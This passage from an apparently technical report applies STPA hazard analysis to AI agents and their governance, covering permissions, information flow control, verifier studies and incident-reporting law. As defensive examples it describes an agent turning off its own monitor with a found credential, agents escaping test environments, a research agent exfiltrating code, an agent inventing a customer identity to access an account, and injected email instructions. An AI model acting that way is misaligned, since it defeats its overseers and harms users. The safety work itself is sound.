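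An *ambiguous or partial signal* (class 2) supports several reasonable interpretations, and the controller picks the wrong one. If a search returns no records, the table may be empty, the search may contain a mistake, or the agent's credential may not let it see the records. A tool that returned a different message for each case would remove the ambiguity.

With a *cached credential* (class 3), the user revokes write access on a settings page, but the agent keeps using a temporary credential that the platform issued an hour earlier. The page shows the new policy correctly, but not that the agent can still write to the database. The platform must either cancel existing credentials as well as refuse new ones, or make credentials expire quickly.

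In class 3, the controller makes the right decision but the *action targets the wrong instance*. A user with two agents open might stop the one that is harmlessly drafting text while the other keeps deleting records. Clear agent names and a confirmation that shows what the selected agent is doing both help.

An archetype is easier to reuse than a detailed scenario, but it leaves out context that a designer needs. The researchers' "cached credential" archetype almost directly suggests a remedy, but their "expertise gap" archetype covers any controller who receives accurate feedback without the knowledge to recognise a problem in it. The analyst still has to establish which knowledge is missing and who could supply it.

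The table's coverage is also uneven. It links 11 archetypes to oversight's failure to end an instance that is producing harmful outputs. The entry closest to the Replit incident, in which the agent runs shell commands beyond the scope of its task, has only two: scope misinterpretation and the use of information from the wrong context. Neither belongs to class 3 or 4, so that entry has no archetype for a misdirected connection or a stored clean-up job. A company using the table as a checklist for database agents would have to add archetypes for both.

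Their constraints on permissions address the database case more directly. An AI system may have only the minimum permissions for its current task, and the company must manage them throughout the task. The company must detect and revoke any excess permissions before the system uses them. If the excess permissions have led to losses, the company must undo every change made with them, including any accounts or credentials the system created. Under the first constraint, an agent that was only developing an application would not have had permission to delete live data.

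### Harm from a sequence of acceptable steps

D-2 concerns one command that the agent should not have run, but harm can also come from several commands that are each acceptable. Suppose that, outside a freeze, a user allows an agent to copy tables, delete any table that has a complete copy, and delete temporary tables when it finishes a task. The agent copies the customer records into a temporary table, deletes the original because a copy exists, and then deletes the temporary table at the end of the task. The records are lost even though every command followed the rules.

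The context part of an unsafe control action can capture this case, because Leveson and Thomas allow it to include previous actions. The analyst could write:

- The agent deletes a temporary table after it has deleted the table from which it made the copy [H-A].
- The agent deletes a table when that table holds the only copy of valid customer records [H-A].

The second version is better because it describes the dangerous state and leaves open how the system got there, so it also covers a case in which a colleague deleted the original. The analyst can find it by working back from H-A. Listing command sequences instead would be impractical, because 20 kinds of command allow 8,000 sequences of three commands and 3.2 million of five. The resulting requirement is that the platform confirm that another complete copy exists before it deletes any table.

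When harm accumulates over many commands, the context of the unsafe control action must include the earlier commands. If the agent may delete up to 100 inactive accounts at a time without asking, 50 permitted commands can remove 5,000. The analyst can write that the agent deletes accounts when it has already deleted more than TBD accounts since the user's last approval. Someone must then choose the limit, and the platform must keep a count that does not reset when the agent starts a new session. Without that count, no controller has the feedback needed to recognise the unsafe context.

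The format works less well when no single step is unsafe by itself. An agent might revise product descriptions every day, changing each so little that a reviewer accepts it. After a year the descriptions may be wrong, but the analyst cannot name the revision that caused the error. A periodic comparison with the original would reveal the change. The analyst derives this check from the safety constraint that live records must be correct, because no single revision provides a context to forbid.

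The steps may also come from different controllers. If a nightly job deletes the temporary table, the agent's last command was safe when it ran, because the copy still existed. The analyst can find this sequence by treating the job as a controller with its own unsafe control actions or as part of a class 4 scenario, but only if the analysis includes the job.

Two of Carlucci and colleagues' archetypes concern combinations of this kind. In one, a control action interrupts an operation between its destructive and constructive stages, as in R-4. Database transactions can prevent this by applying a group of changes together or not at all. In the other, output that is safe in isolation creates a vulnerability when it combines with the existing state of the system. The table links the second archetype only to the agent's failure to write code after a valid instruction. It would fit better under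 the entry for writing vulnerable code, because it concerns code that the agent did write.

Software can search for harmful sequences that an analyst has not imagined. A model checker is a program that explores the possible behaviour of a simplified model of a system and looks for any sequence that violates a stated property. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, propose rules for deriving such properties from the results of STPA. They state the properties in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The requirement on copies could become:

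**G (delete T → another complete copy of T exists)**

"G" means "always" and the arrow means "only if", so the platform may delete table T only if another complete copy exists at that moment. A language model has no written control algorithm to include in the formal model, but the analyst can assume that the agent may issue any permitted command at any time. The checker would then find the sequence in which the agent copies the table, deletes the original and then deletes the copy. It would find a sequence involving the nightly job only if the analyst had included that job in the formal model.

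## Turning safety constraints into enforced limits

STPA produces requirements such as "the platform must refuse to delete live data during a freeze". A written requirement does not stop a command by itself, so someone has to build a check that enforces it and plan for the check failing.

### Three levels of constraint

Carlucci and colleagues wrote three constraints for each of their eight hazards, including H-3: one to prevent the hazardous state, one to detect and leave it, and one to recover after a loss. They describe the third as an informal addition to STPA's two formal levels.

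Their constraints on excess permissions, which belong to hazard H-1, could look like this for a coding agent whose task is to repair one failing test:

| Level | Constraint | What it needs while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The agent may hold only the permissions that repairing the test requires, and only until the task ends | A list of permissions for each kind of task, and credentials that expire |
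| Detect and leave | If the agent holds any other permission, the system must revoke it before the agent can use it | A program that compares the agent's permissions with the list |
| Recover | If the agent has used an excess permission and caused a loss, the company must revoke it and undo every change made with it | A log that links each change to a permission, and backups |

The second constraint is hard to meet because the system must act before the agent does. A program that scans permissions every hour could leave the agent up to an hour to use a permission left over from its previous task. A check on every call would act in time, provided the agent cannot switch it off.

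The first two levels also depend on the list of permissions, which someone has to keep up to date. If the list wrongly includes access to the live database, neither check will be triggered. The company then has to rely on recovery, which begins only once somebody notices the damage.

### Rules for a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to derive rules that software can check. The paper's example is an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has one tool that lists calendar events, one that changes an event and one that sends email.

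In their scenario, a user enters a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and she agrees. The agent then sends her colleagues a notification email that reveals the appointment, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

The researchers start with the stakeholders, who are the user and the other people attending her events. They list what each stakeholder values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. The researchers then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write two requirements:

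- Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has authorised it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

This is a shortened form of STPA. The steps described do not include drawing a control structure or checking for the four types of unsafe control action, so an analyst who followed them could miss an ordering error, such as notifying Bob before the calendar has accepted the change.

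Software cannot check words like "essential" and "promptly", so the researchers rewrite the requirements as specifications. The first specification says that event details must be kept from anyone who is not attending, and that information derived from them must be at least as private. No email may contain information that must be kept from its recipient. The second requires the agent to follow each change to an event directly with one email to every attendee. The rewriting loses some of the meaning of "essential", because the first specification would still allow an email full of irrelevant details about Bob's own meeting.

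Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing the specifications in four ways. A blocklist stops unacceptable actions, such as emailing private data. A mustlist requires certain actions, such as the notification. An allowlist lets safe actions proceed without asking the user. Anything ambiguous or high-stakes needs the user's confirmation.

The mustlist is the hardest to enforce, because a harness can block an email but cannot make the model write one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on run-time limits, covers safety properties, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite point in a sequence of actions. Blocking a call never violates such a rule. The harness could therefore refuse all other calls until the agent has notified Bob. But if the agent stops after moving the meeting, the harness has no call to refuse, and Bob hears nothing. The harness would have to send a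 standard message itself. The same difficulty affects every unsafe control action of the "not provided" type.

### Information flow control

To enforce the privacy rule, software has to track where the information in an email came from. Information flow control (IFC), a technique from the 1970s, does this by giving each piece of data a label that records, for example, who may see it. When a program combines data, the result gets the strictest label among its inputs. Before the data leaves through a tool, the software checks whether the label permits the destination.

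The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret. Anything that draws on secret data becomes secret, and secret data may not go to a public destination. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also describes labels that list the permitted readers. In the calendar example, the label on the meeting would be {user, Bob} and the label on the appointment {user}. Text that draws on both may go only to people in both sets:

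**{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}**

Bob is not in the result, so he may not receive the text.

Labels can also record how much to trust data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps sensitive data from unauthorised recipients, from integrity, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable input. With an integrity label, a stranger's email saying "cancel all meetings" could not lead the agent to change the calendar.

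In an ordinary program, engineers can trace which variables affect which outputs. A language model draws on its whole context window at once, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a sentence. The cautious solution is to treat everything in the context as an influence. For the calendar agent, the rule would be:

```
before send_email(recipient, text):
    readers = everyone
    for each item in the context window:
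        readers = readers ∩ item.allowed_readers
    if recipient is in readers:
        allow the call
    else:
        block the call
```

Suppose the context contains only the meeting with Bob. The rule allows this call:

`send_email(Bob, "Our meeting has moved to 3 pm")`

If the context also contains the appointment, the rule blocks this one:

`send_email(Bob, "I moved our meeting because of a medical appointment")`

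In the second context, it would block the harmless message too, because it checks only what the model has read, not what the model has written. The calendar agent must read both events to find the conflict, so it could never send the notification that the other specification requires.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* warns that an agent's context label can quickly become too restrictive in this way. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Another approach uses two models, so that the one planning the actions never reads the untrusted data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that giving the sensitive tools to separate agents can also reduce the loss of useful work. The user can also approve the release of particular information, which is called declassification.

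Hiding the appointment still does not make the email completely private. The agent chose 3 pm because of the appointment, so under the researchers' own specification the new time is also private. The user's agreement to the new time could count as permission to share it, but Bob may still guess that something came up at noon. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a similar gap in FIDES, an IFC system for agents. FIDES tracks data but not what someone could infer from the program's choice of action.

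### What the guarantee depends on

The pseudocode works only if `allowed_readers` is correct. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to declare what it can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A label could also be "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user.

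MCP does not yet require such labels. According to a post on the standard's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), tool annotations are only hints, and the software using a tool should distrust them by default. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026. A company can vouch for the labels on tools it wrote itself, but Doshi and colleagues say that for tools from an open market, someone would have to certify the labels or limit agents to trusted vendors.

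The researchers modelled their proposal in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

This result guarantees that the rules prevent the leak in the model, for these tools and for sequences up to the chosen length. The guarantee extends to a real agent only if the labels are correct, the tools behave as declared, every call passes through the check, and users who confirm a release understand what they are releasing. The researchers had not yet built the policy engine that would intercept real calls, or measured how often users would have to answer questions.

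*APPA* (2026), another working IFC system, looks for a permitted way to continue when a rule blocks a call, instead of ending the task. In tests on a security benchmark and on office workflows, it achieved 64.2–91% utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Even if future attacks resemble those tested, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a more complete path from STPA to running code. It derives 29 principles from its STPA analysis and ties each to a specific enforcement point in the released tool. Twenty-one shape the analysis that the tool writes, and eight govern the software around the model. Because the tool only produces hazard analyses, this is weak evidence about agents with broad access to other systems.

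### Prompt, harness or connected system

A limit can be an instruction in the prompt, a rule in the harness, or a restriction in the system the agent connects to. In an opinion piece for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read financial records and propose corrections, but should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details.

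| Place | The limit | What it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction not to change bank details | The model receives the instruction and follows it | The harness drops the instruction, or the model gives more weight to finishing the task |
| Harness | A rule that blocks the change until a person approves it | Every call passes through the harness, and the rule covers every tool that can make the change | Someone adds a tool that the rule does not mention |
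| Connected system | A credential that can read invoices and save proposals but cannot edit suppliers | The system offers permissions this narrow, and the agent has no broader credential | An administrator reuses a credential with full access |

A prompt can express almost any limit, including one that is hard to define, but it does not enforce anything. A limit built into the agent's credential holds even if the model and the harness both fail. However, if the agent has permission to edit supplier records, the accounting system cannot check whether new bank details came from the supplier or from a fraudulent email. The harness can check this if it has recorded where the details came from.

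Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions need trustworthy records of where data came from, but many harnesses do not use such records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the protections supplied with agents mostly check one call or one prompt at a time.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information flow control (IFC) on top of access control that gives the agent as few permissions as possible. The company should therefore first remove every permission the task doesn't need, then restrict the rest with harness rules. Describing these limits in the prompt is still useful because it helps the agent avoid wasting time on calls the software will block.

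### The 94% and 5% figures

Blocking unsafe calls does not ensure that an agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights one in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers call this gap the "verifier tax", but rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" because it comes from a single study in a narrow domain.

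Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran that study, *The Verifier Tax*, on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each in three arrangements: acting directly, with a verifier that checked each proposed action, and with a verifier that also had the company's written policy. The verifier was another copy of the same model. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the harness accepted the third anyway.

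Running each task three times in each arrangement gave 2,970 runs. A run counted as safe and correct if the final database was right and the agent had broken no rules. Violations included changing an order before checking the customer's identity, acting without explicit confirmation, and making up an identifier.

The 94% figure (94.1% before rounding) applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. It is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier caught, not the share of runs it made safe. The results without a verifier provide a baseline for the 5% figure.

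| Model and setting | Correct, no verifier | Correct, verifier with policy | Safe and correct, no verifier | Safe and correct, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The models completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier, so enforcement did not cause the low rate of safe completion. These results therefore do not support the claim, listed by Dantas and colleagues, that enforcement reduces safe completion. The models also failed most tasks outright, which limited how many they could complete safely. The verifier's clearest drawback was the extra computation, since setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

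The verifier caught 94% of bad proposals, yet nearly every successful run broke a rule. One missed violation is enough to make a run unsafe, but the verifier and the final audit also seem to have applied different standards. The audit found made-up identifiers or similar errors in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent searched for an invented "John Doe" and gained access to an account. The verifier's instructions were to approve searches for a customer, so it would probably have allowed this one.

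In Sah and colleagues' data, more than 95% of rejections were not followed by another rejection in the same turn, and only 28 runs reached the limit of three. Dantas and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that blocked agents keep trying new fabrications.

The study also provides little evidence about fixed rules, because its verifier was a language model. Sah and colleagues do propose a fixed check that each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small fixed checks on tool inputs and the state of a database, and found that they could increase the number of completed tasks by stopping errors that would have made a task impossible to finish correctly.

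What the agent can do after a block matters too. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Fixed rules can also block good work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. A company that tests an enforced limit should therefore measure both how many calls the limit blocks and how many tasks the agent completes safely with and without it.

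### Constraints that resist formal rules

Some constraints, such as "stay within the intent of the task", have no obvious formal version. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared calendar, and it deletes a weekly meeting that nobody has attended for months. The agent had permission to delete events, and no label records whether the user wanted to keep this one.

The company can narrow the task until its intent is easier to state. For this reason, Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task. Another option is to write a rule for each task. For example, the agent could list the 12 events it proposes to delete, and once the user approves the list, the harness would block any other deletion. This works if the agent can predict what it will need to do.

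A language model could instead write the rule from the user's request, but it may get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. A user would still need to see examples of what the rule allows and blocks, because a wrong rule can still be valid in form.

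A simple cap, such as 20 deletions per task, limits the damage if the agent misunderstands the user's intent, even though the cap does not capture that intent. *What Can Be Enforced?* includes such caps among the rules that software can enforce exactly.

A second model can judge whether each action fits the request. *What Can Be Enforced?* treats such a judge as an approximation of a rule, with separate error rates for false alarms and missed violations. Making the judge stricter reduces missed violations but increases false alarms.

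Showing the judge very little can make it harder to mislead. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model sees only the protected records and the proposed output, and decides whether they are related. Misleading text elsewhere in the conversation cannot influence it. A judge of intent has to see more, because it needs the user's request and enough of the agent's work to interpret the action.

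The user knows best what she intended, but asking for her approval works only if the requests are few. For other actions, the calendar could keep deleted events for 30 days and send her a list of them, so she can restore the weekly meeting. For high-stakes work where neither approval nor recovery is good enough, Doshi and colleagues accept that an agent may need very limited autonomy or may be the wrong tool.

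## Companies, auditors and regulators as controllers

A harness can block a deletion, but people decide what it blocks, who may change its rules and whether the agent runs. Those people answer to executives, who answer to a board, and the company answers to regulators and courts. An analyst can treat each of these parties as a controller.

### The levels above the developer's teams

Governance terms translate fairly directly into STPA terms. A legal duty is a safety constraint on the company, and passing the law is a control action by the legislature. Fines and orders to take a model off the market are also control actions, while incident reports are feedback.

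| Level | Control actions | Feedback | What its process model must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Pause an agent, narrow its permissions, adjust the monitors | Alerts, logs, test results | What the agents can do, and which safeguards work at the moment |
| Executives | Approve or halt a deployment, fund the safety team, delegate authority | Risk reports, requests from the safety team | How much risk remains after the safeguards |
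| Board | Appoint and remove executives, set conditions on major decisions | Briefings, committee reports, anonymous reports from staff | Whether the executives follow the company's own safety rules |
| Outside auditor | Demand records and access, where a contract or law allows it | Records, interviews, the auditor's own tests | How the safeguards work in practice |
| Regulator | Demand information, impose a fine, restrict a model | Incident reports, risk summaries, complaints | Which companies need intervention, and how urgently |
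| Legislature | Pass and amend laws, set the regulator's powers and budget | The regulator's reports, hearings, news coverage | Whether the law still fits the technology |

Each level mostly sees what the level below chooses to pass on. A safety team may know that one monitor misses a certain kind of session. The executives may see a report that rates monitoring as adequate, and the board may see only that no rating has changed since the last quarter. The board's process model is then wrong, even though nobody lied. An anonymous reporting channel to the board helps because it bypasses the executives.

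A loss scenario can also begin high in the control structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI company whose internal research agent might try to send confidential code out of the company. In one scenario, the team running the safeguards detects an attempt but delays the shutdown because the agent is working on a high-priority project. The team has told itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. Training the team to recognise attacks would not help, since it recognised this one. Before an incident occurs, the executives have to give the team the authority to shut the agent down.

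As with the sepsis warning, the auditor's place in the diagram depends on whether anyone has to act on the findings. The auditor counts as a controller if, for example, a regulator or a contract forbids deployment until the company has fixed the problems. Mylius treats requests from outside parties as control actions and the company's answers as feedback, which is reasonable only if the company has to answer.

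### What STECA found in published safety frameworks

STPA requires a control structure, and outsiders cannot see the one inside an AI company. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming developed in a 2015 MIT thesis, suits this situation because it works from a concept of operations, which describes how people intend to run a system. The analyst checks whether every control loop in the description is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether controllers with related duties coordinate.

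AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out when each company will add safeguards or hold back a model. They also used the companies' risk reports, the EU's AI Act and California's *SB 53*, which requires the largest AI developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents.

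In the first of two passes, they recorded each control relationship as a row with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel, and marked anything the sources left out as absent. They did not count an omission as a gap if the practice was universal in the industry, but they still asked who governed that practice. In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with operational research, whistleblower accounts and investigative reporting, and judged each requirement to be evidenced, violated or unknown. Regulators can use the unknowns to decide what information to request.

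The first pass produced 21 rows and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The sources say a good deal about monitors, sandboxes and code review, where most of the gaps concern whether a described safeguard is fast or thorough enough. They say much less about who sets policy. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the regular summaries that SB 53 requires
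- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Similarly, the sources describe enforcing rules in software through access control, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes, but they do not identify who writes the rules for any of these. An engineer who wants an agent to run a new command can ask to add it to the list of permitted commands. If nobody owns the list, nobody is responsible for checking whether its entries, each sensible when added, now allow something dangerous in combination.

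Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive safety officer may authorise temporary internal deployment of a model before an audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with authority to narrow a deployment. However, another row of their table gives the same officer power to "authorise or restrict" capability levels and deployment scope. This makes the gap smaller, but it is still serious because no source names the person who can pull back a model already in use.

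Five of the 21 rows in their table have no feedback channel, another gap that they do not emphasise. Two of the five are the safety officer's decisions on scaling and on early deployment. The officer therefore has considerable authority, but the public record does not establish what information the officer must have before using it.

These findings are about documents, and the researchers stress that a company may have an owner for every one of these tasks without disclosing it. Even so, outsiders cannot hold a company to an unpublished assignment. The researchers' generic company is also a composite of three companies, which can mislead in two ways. A clear statement from one company fills a gap for all three, and a gap in the composite is weak evidence of how any single company works.

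The frameworks they used were OpenAI's of April 2025, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Anthropic's version 3.0 of February 2026. A revised framework closes one of these gaps only if it names a role, gives that role a specific power and states what information the role will receive. A sentence such as "we will pause if necessary" does none of this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, which gives them a regular chance to close these gaps.

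Later US guidance would give senior leadership part of the missing authority. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend starting or resuming training runs, evaluations and deployments only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. They also recommend shutdown policies for control failures and for monitors that stop working. A company that adopted both recommendations would have named who decides whether to restart an agent and set a rule for stopping one. It would still need to name who may narrow a deployment because of a loss of confidence alone, before anything has failed.

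### California's SB 53

For any reporting rule, an analyst can ask who receives the report, how quickly, and what the recipient can then do. If the recipient cannot do anything, the control loop is open, however good the report is.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Both periods start at discovery, so neither limits how long the company can take to notice the incident.

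The report can be short. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the required contents as the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include the cause or the remedy, so an official could learn that an agent had evaded its monitor without learning whether the company had fixed the problem.

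California's SB 53 allows the state's emergency office and attorney general to pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies. The emergency office must also begin publishing annual anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the Act, such as failing to report. A company that promptly reports a dangerous incident has complied, and the Act gives neither office the power to order the company to stop the agent.

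This makes SB 53 mainly a slow loop. Reports reach the legislature, which may amend the law a year or two later. The fifteen-day reporting deadline is short enough for that purpose but too long to help stop an agent during an incident, which remains the company's job.

The penalty also applies when a large developer violates the Act by not following its own published framework, which makes the framework a constraint that the state can enforce. The gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found therefore have legal consequences. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise that a named officer will pause a model when its monitoring fails, but has little to check if the framework mentions only "some capability to pause".

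The law's definition of an incident leaves out many events a safety engineer would want to know about. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts even without injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California Assembly staff describe catastrophic risks as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

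The California Legislature also requires large developers to send the emergency office a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company proposes. These summaries could warn the state before an incident, but the company writes them itself. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual third-party audits. The enacted version does not require them. The state therefore depends on the company to notice a problem and describe it accurately, much like an agent's owner who has only the agent's own reports.

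### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act gives its regulator more information. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

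Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had enforcement powers over these models. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

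As the Act is written, this control loop is closed, because the Commission gets feedback that the company does not write and can act on the danger as well as on a missing report. How well it works will depend on things the Act cannot supply, such as enough staff who can evaluate an advanced model and evaluations that finish before the provider replaces the model.

The control loop is weakest for coding agents used inside AI companies. An order to withdraw a model from the market does not stop its developer from using it on its own codebase. Recital 97 also indicates that the obligations should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes a company's software may well be essential to its products, so it is debatable whether this exemption applies.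 SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly, but its powers are weaker.

### The October practices on control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) addresses events that neither law clearly covers. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The agencies wrote the document after AI agents escaped from several companies' test environments. It defines a control incident as significant "uninstructed actions" by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify without harming anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

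"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent deletes records because of an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, the agencies treat the deletion as instructed, and it would normally fall under the rules for cyberattacks. The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause. It matters less for hazard analysis, because an uninstructed deletion would leave the database in the same hazardous state, and the same enforced limit would have prevented either one. A regulator that counts only control incidents would therefore overlook attacks that also show the limit is missing.

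The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several are safety constraints on the company that would fit easily into an STPA table. The agencies advise companies to restrict each agent's access to what its task requires, set criteria for scoring severity, run drills, and create a channel through which outsiders can report what an agent has done to them. This channel gives the company feedback that doesn't pass through the agent or the company's own monitors.

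The conditions for recovery are the most concrete. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should confirm before restarting an agent that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record what risk it has accepted. Restarting an agent before these checks is, in effect, a "too early" unsafe control action.

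The control loop breaks at reporting. Companies should first meet any legal duties, then voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. They should also notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised. Because these practices are voluntary, they set no enforceable deadline and give the two centres no power to stop an agent or penalise a company for not reporting. Victims depend on the company to notice the incident and then decide to tell them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this leaves them dangerously exposed.

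Other controllers may still give the practices some force. National Law Review, whose contributors are lawyers, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A court or an insurer could then impose a cost that the three agencies cannot. NIST can also use the reports to improve its own guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned revision of NIST's general incident-response handbook, which may include a part on harm from malfunctions and unintended actions.

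| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Centres at NIST and the NSA, affected parties and, where appropriate, the public |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Without undue delay | No enforceable deadline |
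| What the recipient can do | Forward it, publish anonymised totals, seek a penalty for a breach of the Act | Demand documents, evaluate the model, require changes, restrict or withdraw it, impose fines | Learn from it and revise the guidance |

Suppose a coding agent finds a credential and uses it to turn off its own monitor for an hour, doing no damage, and an engineer discovers this the next morning. Under the October practices, this is a control incident, and the company should report it voluntarily. Under the EU Act, it is probably not a serious incident, because that definition depends on harm such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Under SB 53, the company would have to decide whether the agent used deception and whether the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it could plausibly answer no to both. A regulator could learn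 a great deal about the company's safeguards from the event but might never hear of it.

A general US rule on reporting cyber incidents would cover part of this gap. It would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November. The rule would help in the example only if the company counted as critical infrastructure and the hour without monitoring counted as a substantial cyber incident. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would set a 72-hour limit for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

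### Feeding STPA into safety frameworks

An AI company's safety framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. The company uses evaluations to find out whether a model has reached one. When Mylius reviewed the frameworks in 2025, the companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but did not describe a systematic method. He maps the outputs of STPA onto 14 governance processes. The table below shows four of these processes, with examples based on the scenarios in his analysis.

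| Governance process | What STPA contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Unsafe control actions that depend on how capable the model is | An auditor may approve malicious code if the agent is persuasive enough, so persuasion needs a threshold |
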